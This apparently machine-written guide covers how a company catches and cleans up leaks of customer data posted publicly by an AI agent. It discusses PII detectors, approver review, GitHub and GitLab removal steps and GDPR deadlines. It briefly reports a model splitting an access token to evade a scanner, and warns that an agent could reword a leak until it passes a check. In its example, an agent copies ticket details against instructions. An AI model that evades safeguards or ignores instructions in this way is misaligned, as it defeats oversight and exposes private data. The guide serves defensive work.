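Presidio has particular trouble with incomplete details. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 7% of the most sensitive details, which include health information, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The mix of languages puts Presidio at a disadvantage, so an English-speaking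 support desk should see better results. But even in English, Presidio has no obvious way to recognise that a mention of a root canal is private health information.

Newer small models are good at detecting numbers with a fixed format. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) adjusted four detectors, including their own, so that each falsely flagged any given type of personal detail in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, all four found at least 98% of email addresses. They found 81% to over 99% of phone numbers, depending on the detector and the test set. Hsu and Berlin's detector is small enough to scan every post with little compute, but it covers only 12 kinds of identifier, which don't include names.

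A company can also train a detector on its own text. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, a general language model, on 100 labelled German support messages. It reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's filter without extra training. Uppala seems to have scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently, so the real gain may be smaller. But labelling a few hundred old tickets is a modest job for a support team, and the company could also use the labels to test how well its detectors work on its own customers' messages.

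### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 posts a month and 30 of them contain private information. The check flags 90% of those 30 and 5% of the harmless posts.

| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With private information | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Harmless | 970 | about 49 | about 921 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 76 | about 924 |

Only 27 of the 76 alerts are real, or roughly one in three, although the check sounds accurate. The harmless posts outnumber the others so heavily that a small percentage of them exceeds nearly all of the leaks. In general,

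share of alerts that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the recall, *b* is the share of posts with private information and *f* is the share of harmless posts that set off an alarm. If the company improves its instructions until only 5 posts in 1,000 contain private information, the share of real alerts falls to about 8%, or one in twelve. The check hasn't become worse, but to the people who read its alerts it will seem useless.

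*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes a search for web pages that exposed people's data through links in text messages. The researchers ran text recognition on 87,080 pages and had a language model flag the suspicious ones. People confirmed 553 of the 1,916 pages it flagged (29%). The model also flagged 1,958 items in the data behind the pages, but people confirmed only 148 of them (8%). Most of the false alarms in that data concerned public information, such as a company's contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore.

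IssueGuard had a similar drop in precision, from 92% on the test set to 51% for secrets in 178 real repositories. Its recall fell only from 93% to 87%.

Adding a second detector with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would reduce missed leaks from three a month to fewer than one, but it would increase false alarms from 49 to about 95. Lowering a single detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would do more to reduce the workload, leaving about five false alarms a month, and 85% of its alerts would be real.

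Even the worse version saves time, since checking its 76 alerts a month at two minutes each takes about two and a half hours, compared with 33 hours to read every post. *Hardening x402* argues that false alarms are better than missed leaks, because someone can release a blocked message later but can't take back a leaked one. That holds as long as the people handling the alerts keep reading them.

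The gateway can first send a flagged draft back to the agent for a rewrite, so that reviewers don't have to handle the easy cases. One attempt is enough. With repeated attempts, the agent could end up with wording that reveals the same fact but passes the check, much as OpenAI's model split an access token to get it past a scanner.

### What the approver needs to see

When an alert survives the rewrite, someone has to decide. Ines Varga, the support lead, can do this better than the engineer who is waiting for the repair, because she knows the customers and has less reason to hurry. Suppose the agent had added a sentence saying that the fault affects "clinics on the Group plan". Varga's screen might show this:

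| Item | What Varga sees |
|---|---|
| Draft | The full title and text, with "clinics on the Group plan" highlighted |
| Source | SUP-2291 next to the draft, with the matching words highlighted |
| Destination | A new issue in the booking software's main repository |
| Who can read it | Anyone on the internet |
| Reason for the alert | The ticket mentions the customer's plan and trade |

Varga needs to see the source because a draft can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the customer wrote. She also needs to be told in plain words who will be able to read the post, because a repository's name doesn't show whether it is public. For a pull request, the screen should also include the branch name, the commit messages, any new test data and the images at full size. The gateway should check the repository's visibility again when it posts, in case someone has made the repository public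 since she approved the draft.

People can miss private details even when they are looking for them. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 developers, testers and managers to submit issue reports and check them for secrets. The participants knew what to look for, but 66% still submitted at least one secret when they worked without an automated tool. Some participants had ties to the researchers, and the test involved keys rather than names, but someone who overlooks a token in a log will presumably overlook a surname there too. In an earlier survey of 50 practitioners by Ahmed and colleagues, 36 relied on reading issues by eye, 14 noticed a secret only when someone pointed it out, and none used an automated tool.

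The evidence that repeated requests make approvers careless is less direct. Apiiro found the passwords in commands that developers had permanently approved, apparently without noticing or minding that the passwords were there. UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, collected 18,470 public copies of the same settings file and found that developers had given Claude Code extensive rights to download, change and delete files without asking. Both studies cover only people who published a file that should have stayed private, and these people may be less careful than most. Some may have granted the rights deliberately. Nobody seems to have measured how soon people who approve public posts stop reading them.

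The company can measure this for its own approvers by occasionally adding a draft with a planted leak to the queue and blocking it from publication whatever they decide. If Varga catches eight out of ten planted leaks, then each month the check flags 27 of the 30 real leaks, she stops about 22 of those, and about 8 become public instead of 3. If her score drops as the number of alerts rises, the company should reduce the false alarms before it adds another detector. Her screen also shouldn't have a "don't ask again" button.

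## Removing a leak and notifying the people affected

Suppose that Ines Varga is away and her stand-in approves a bad draft. At 16:10 on Wednesday 23 September 2026, the agent posts the careless issue about Southlight Dental on GitHub. The issue names Niamh O'Hanlon and mentions her root canal. An engineer notices it the next morning. In this example, the clinics and the software maker are all in Ireland, so one data-protection law covers everyone.

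The maker should stop the agent, record what it exposed, remove the text, look for copies, notify the people affected and fix the route by which the text leaked. These steps have to overlap, because the legal deadlines for notifying people are already running while the maker searches for copies.

### The first hour

The maker stops the agent by revoking its GitHub credential. Ending the session isn't enough, because a Jira rule or a new message in a watched channel could start another.

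Someone then saves the issue's title, text, images, comments and edit history in the private ticket, along with the time the agent posted it. Without this record, the maker may later be unable to tell O'Hanlon exactly what strangers could read about her. The record should also include the agent's session log, which shows which other tickets the agent had read and so which other customers to check. Few people should have access to the record, because it is one more copy of a patient's details.

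A person should do the public clean-up, because an agent asked to remove Southlight Dental's details may name Southlight in a comment or commit message describing the removal. People make this mistake too, with notes such as "Deleted patient data for Southlight Dental". "Removed text posted in error" is enough, and any discussion should stay in the private ticket.

### What editing, hiding and deleting do

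Editing the issue is the quickest repair, but it leaves the private text in the edit history. Anyone who can read the repository can also read that history, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. The comment's author, or anyone with write access, has to open the history and delete the revision containing the private text. GitHub still shows who made the edit and when.

Users can edit the opening text of an issue or pull request but, unlike later comments, can't delete it separately, according to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*. To remove it completely, the maker has to delete the whole issue. By default, nobody can delete issues in an organisation's repositories until one of its owners enables deletion for all of them, according to GitHub's *Allowing people to delete issues in your organization*.

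| Action on GitHub | What the public can still see |
|---|---|
| Edit an issue's text or a comment | The old text, in the edit history |
| Edit it and delete the old revision | Who edited it and when |
| Change an issue's title | The old title, in the list of events on the page |
| Hide a comment | The whole comment, after one click |
| Delete a comment | A note that someone deleted a comment |
| Delete an issue | A "not found" page, though GitHub's programming interface reveals the deletion |
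| Archive a pull request | A "not found" page |

The careless issue has "Southlight Dental" and the account number in its title, so editing can't fully clean it and the maker should delete it. For pull requests, GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026) announced an option in July that makes a pull request visible only to the repository's administrators. GitHub says this hides the pull request without deleting it, so the maker still has to deal with the commits separately.

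On GitLab, a faster first step is to make the issue confidential. Project members with at least the Reporter role can do this by editing the issue, and then delete it later, according to GitLab's *Confidential issues*. Earlier versions of comments seem to be less of a problem there, since GitLab's *Store history of deleted/edited comments in database* proposes keeping them, which implies that GitLab wasn't doing so. But GitLab's *Comments and threads* says that paying customers' projects show earlier versions of an issue's description. When GitLab first tried this feature on its own projects, users couldn't redact those versions. GitLab's *Dogfooding* mentions a planned fix, but whoever edits a description should still open the comparison afterwards and check that the private text is gone.

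Removing text from an issue does not recall emails that already contain it. GitHub emails new issues to people who watch a repository, unless they have turned this off, with the text as the agent first wrote it. GitLab also emails users when someone mentions them, even if the mention is added to an old comment, so anyone cleaning up a GitLab comment should avoid adding a colleague's username. The maker can ask its own staff to delete their emails, but it may not know every outsider who received one.

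### Removing a commit message

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long code calculated from the commit's contents, its message and the hash of the commit before it. If the maker changes one message, the hashes of that commit and all later ones change. The maker then has to replace the public history with the new version, a step called a force push.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends the program git-filter-repo. GitHub's sample commands delete files or replace text inside them, so they could remove the name "ohanlon_southlight" from a test. They don't change commit messages, which need a separate option, `--replace-message`. The maker also has to delete any branch with a revealing name.

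Rewriting a repository's history removes the digital signatures from commits and can disrupt open pull requests. If a colleague with an old copy of the repository updates it and pushes as usual, the private text comes back. Anyone with an old copy can also compare it with the new history to see which commits changed, and GitHub warns that this can lead people to the sensitive data.

The difficulty of removing a leak therefore depends on how widely the commit has spread. ramimac.me's *Removing sensitive data from a Github repository* (2022) gives separate instructions for data in a pull request and data already merged into the main branch. An unmerged branch that only the agent has used is easy to rewrite. If the only private detail is a customer's name in a two-year-old commit message, and thousands of people have copied the project, it may be better to leave the name there, provided the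 customer agrees.

After a force push, the old commit can survive in other people's clones (copies on their own machines) and forks (copies under their own GitHub accounts). It also remains available on GitHub through pull requests that refer to it and at its own web address. Only GitHub Support can clear the pull requests and the cached pages. Support asks for the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the first changed commit. If no fork still contains the data, Support also purges it from GitHub's servers.

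GitHub Support removes only sensitive data, and only if cancelling a credential wouldn't solve the problem. Details of a patient's treatment should qualify, but a customer's name might not. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' instructions, *Sensitive info*, tell programmers to use the same procedure for personal and health information, including the request to GitHub Support.

On GitLab, the maker has to choose the right tool. GitLab's *Reduce repository size* warns that its method for purging large files is unsuitable for sensitive data, because a database keeps the removed content visible. *Repository size* describes other functions that delete a file's contents or replace confidential text in it. These appear to work only on files, so the maker would still need to rewrite a commit message by hand. For leaks by GitLab's own staff, *Purge Git data* begins with deleting the merge request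 (GitLab's name for a pull request), because automatic cleaning may not happen soon enough.

### Deleted commits that people found again

Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* showed that outsiders could still open commits from deleted forks and repositories. GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so a commit can remain available through one of them after another is deleted. In three popular repositories belonging to an AI company, Leon and his colleagues at Truffle Security found 40 working keys in commits from deleted forks. An outsider doesn't need a commit's full hash, since GitHub accepts shortened ones, and a program can try all 65,536 possible four-character codes.

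A public archive of GitHub events makes it faster to search for removed commits. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched the archive for pushes that contained no new commits, a sign that someone had moved a branch back to remove a commit. He then retrieved the removed commits from GitHub. Going back to 2020, he found thousands of working secrets, including a key with full control over the repositories of Istio, software that many large companies use.

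Truffle Security sells a tool for finding secrets, but GitHub's own documentation supports the company's main claim. Both searches were for keys, though a retrieved commit also includes its message. Leon's statement that the data stays available "forever" is too strong when no fork has it, because GitHub Support can then purge it. But someone has to request the purge, and many developers probably assume that the force push was enough.

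### Archives and search caches

GH Archive publishes a record of public GitHub activity, including new issues and comments, in hourly files. The agent posted at 16:10 in Ireland, or 15:10 in Coordinated Universal Time, so the maker can download the 15:00 file for that day and look for the agent's issue. If the issue is there, deleting it on GitHub won't remove it from the archive. Other services republish the data, including *OpenGitHub*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with separate tables for issues, comments and pull requests, and *GitHub Events*, a copy that Snowflake provides to its data customers.

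Recent commit messages are less exposed this way. GitHub (2025) announced that it would remove commit summaries and counts from its event feed that October, which may also make Brizinov's search harder for newer pushes. The only issue field the announcement lists for removal describes the author's relationship to the project, so the issue's text presumably still reaches the archive. GitHub has also cut its feed's history from 90 days to 30, but this does not affect copies that others have already made.

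Search engines keep copies too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1174* (2025) summarises a report by Lasso Security that Microsoft Copilot, Microsoft's general chat assistant, could return material from repositories that had been public only briefly. Bing had cached pages from more than 20,000 repositories that their owners later deleted or made private. Microsoft reportedly rated the problem low severity and only partly fixed it. The maker should search Google and Bing for a distinctive phrase from the issue and use their removal forms if an old copy appears. It should also ask a few chat assistants about the fault without mentioning O'Hanlon's name.

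### Text in other people's repositories

If a volunteer's fork contains the private text, the maker has to ask the volunteer to remove it. GitHub won't give out fork owners' contact details. In its removal policy, it suggests opening an issue in the owner's repository if there is no other way to reach them, but a public issue asking someone to delete a patient's name would draw attention to the leak. An issue that says only "Please contact us about a privacy matter" would be safer.

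If the owner doesn't respond, the maker can turn to GitHub, but its private-information policy may not apply. The policy covers confidential content that creates a specific security risk, such as passwords, government identity numbers or details that expose someone to physical danger. A company's name alone doesn't qualify, and the mention of O'Hanlon's root canal probably doesn't either. GitHub takes privacy complaints through a separate contact form.

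A request to remove qualifying content must include a link to each file, the line numbers and an explanation of the risk. GitHub usually gives the repository's owner a chance to edit the file first, and disables the repository if the owner does nothing. GitHub doesn't search for forks, so the request has to list them. If there are more than 100 forks, GitHub may disable them all after the requester has checked a representative sample.

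### Where to look for further leaks

One leaked issue is a reason to look for other leaks, starting with everything else the agent posted from that ticket or during that session. The search should include pull requests, commit messages, branch names, test data and images. The maker can then use the list from the outbound check to search its public repositories for all its customers' names and account numbers.

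The maker also has to look outside its own area on GitHub, since most of the screenshot repositories Glow found were under employees' usernames. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, the security company Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found working secrets from 65% of them. Many were in deleted forks, developers' own repositories and gists, which are single files or notes that users publish on GitHub. One of the companies had no public repositories. The maker should ask employees which personal accounts they have used with coding agents and check those accounts with their permission.

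Outsiders may notice a leak first, and they need somewhere to report it. When Wiz warned the affected companies, about half of its messages failed to arrive or received no answer. A monitored address for privacy reports on the project's front page would let outsiders report a leak without opening another public issue.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, covers information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the information. A processor, which handles information for a controller, has fewer duties.

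The maker is the controller for Pickering's contact details, because it keeps them to run its support desk. For the information about O'Hanlon's treatment, the controller is probably Southlight and the maker its processor. The agent is neither a controller nor a processor, so the maker can't pass the responsibility to it. The UK's data-protection regulator similarly said in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy.

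The careless issue broke two principles in Article 5, even if nobody ever opened it. Purpose limitation bars an organisation from using personal data in ways incompatible with its purpose in collecting the data. Pickering wrote to get an export repaired, and publishing her patient's treatment is incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and the programmers needed to know only about the apostrophe.

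Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. The definition includes accidents, so a leak can be a breach even if nobody broke in. European regulators treat an email sent to the wrong person as a breach, for example. A company would have a stronger case that no breach occurred if it had set up an integration to copy tickets into public pull requests, because the software then worked as configured. But to argue this, it would have to admit that it published its customers' tickets on purpose.

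Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data-protection authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible. Regulators count the 72 hours from when the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. The notice describes the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the company's response. The controller can send missing details later. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

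The same article requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. It gives the processor no exception for minor breaches, so the maker has to tell Southlight about O'Hanlon even if it thinks no harm will follow. This duty would apply even if the clinics were in New Zealand, because the maker is in the EU.

Article 34 of the GDPR requires the controller to tell the people affected, in plain language, if the risk to them is high. The GDPR gives extra protection to health information, but dental treatment is less sensitive than many other kinds, and the issue was public for less than a day. Southlight could reasonably argue that the risk to O'Hanlon is high or that it isn't. It should probably tell her in either case, because copies may still exist and she would otherwise have no chance to look for them or object. For Pickering, the main risk is a convincing scam.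 That justifies notifying the authority, and the maker is already talking to her.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. A company should check which rule is in force when it has a leak.

### One leak, day by day

All times are Irish.

| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
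| Wed 23 September, 16:10 | The agent opens the public issue | |
| Thu 24 September, 10:00 | Varga's stand-in confirms that the issue names a patient | The maker is now aware, so its 72 hours end on Sunday at 10:00 |
| 10:05 | An engineer revokes the agent's credential | To prevent further posts |
| 10:10 | The stand-in saves the issue and session log in the private ticket | Evidence for the notices |
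| 10:20 | She edits the text and deletes the old revision | O'Hanlon's details leave the page after 18 hours and 10 minutes |
| 10:45 | An owner of the GitHub organisation enables deletion and deletes the issue | The title still named Southlight |
| 11:00 | The stand-in phones Pickering and then sends her the details in writing | Article 33, a processor's duty. Southlight's own 72 hours begin |
| Thu afternoon | Engineers search forks, archives, search engines and employees' accounts | |
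| Fri 25 September | The maker notifies the authority about Pickering's data, and Southlight about O'Hanlon's | Article 33 |
| Fri afternoon | Southlight phones O'Hanlon | Article 34, or caution if the risk isn't high |
| Mon 28 September | The maker finds a test named "ohanlon_southlight" in a volunteer's fork, asks the volunteer to delete it and tells Southlight. Southlight updates its notice | Article 33 allows information in stages |
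| Wed 30 September | The agent passes a new test and receives a new credential | |

The 72 hours include weekends, so a company that waits until Monday to consult its lawyer may miss the deadline. If it files late, it must explain the delay.

### When only the company's name leaks

If the issue had said only that "Southlight Dental's export fails", the GDPR would probably not apply, because a company's name usually isn't information about a person. It can be if the business is one person trading under her own name. If the issue added "their IT lead says" and Southlight had only one IT lead, the GDPR probably would apply, because the phrase would identify that person.

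The maker may still have broken its contract. Many business contracts treat a customer's identity, plan and technical problems as confidential, and some require notice of any leak within a day. These duties apply even if no person was at risk, and a breach may allow the customer to claim damages or end the contract. Somebody should therefore read the contract on the first morning, while the engineers are still removing the text. The contract may also forbid the maker from naming Southlight in a public statement about the incident, even an apology.

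### Correcting the route

Before the maker lets the agent post again, it has to find out how O'Hanlon's name got past each safeguard. In this case, the agent copied the ticket despite its instructions, and the stand-in approved the draft. If an integration had attached the ticket automatically, the maker would need to disconnect that integration from public repositories.

Someone should also delete any notes the agent saved about Southlight and add a copy of the ticket, with invented names, to the test set. The stand-in needs the same training as Varga, including drafts with planted leaks. The maker can keep issue deletion enabled or keep an organisation owner on call, since Southlight's name stayed in the title for another 25 minutes while the engineers looked for an owner.
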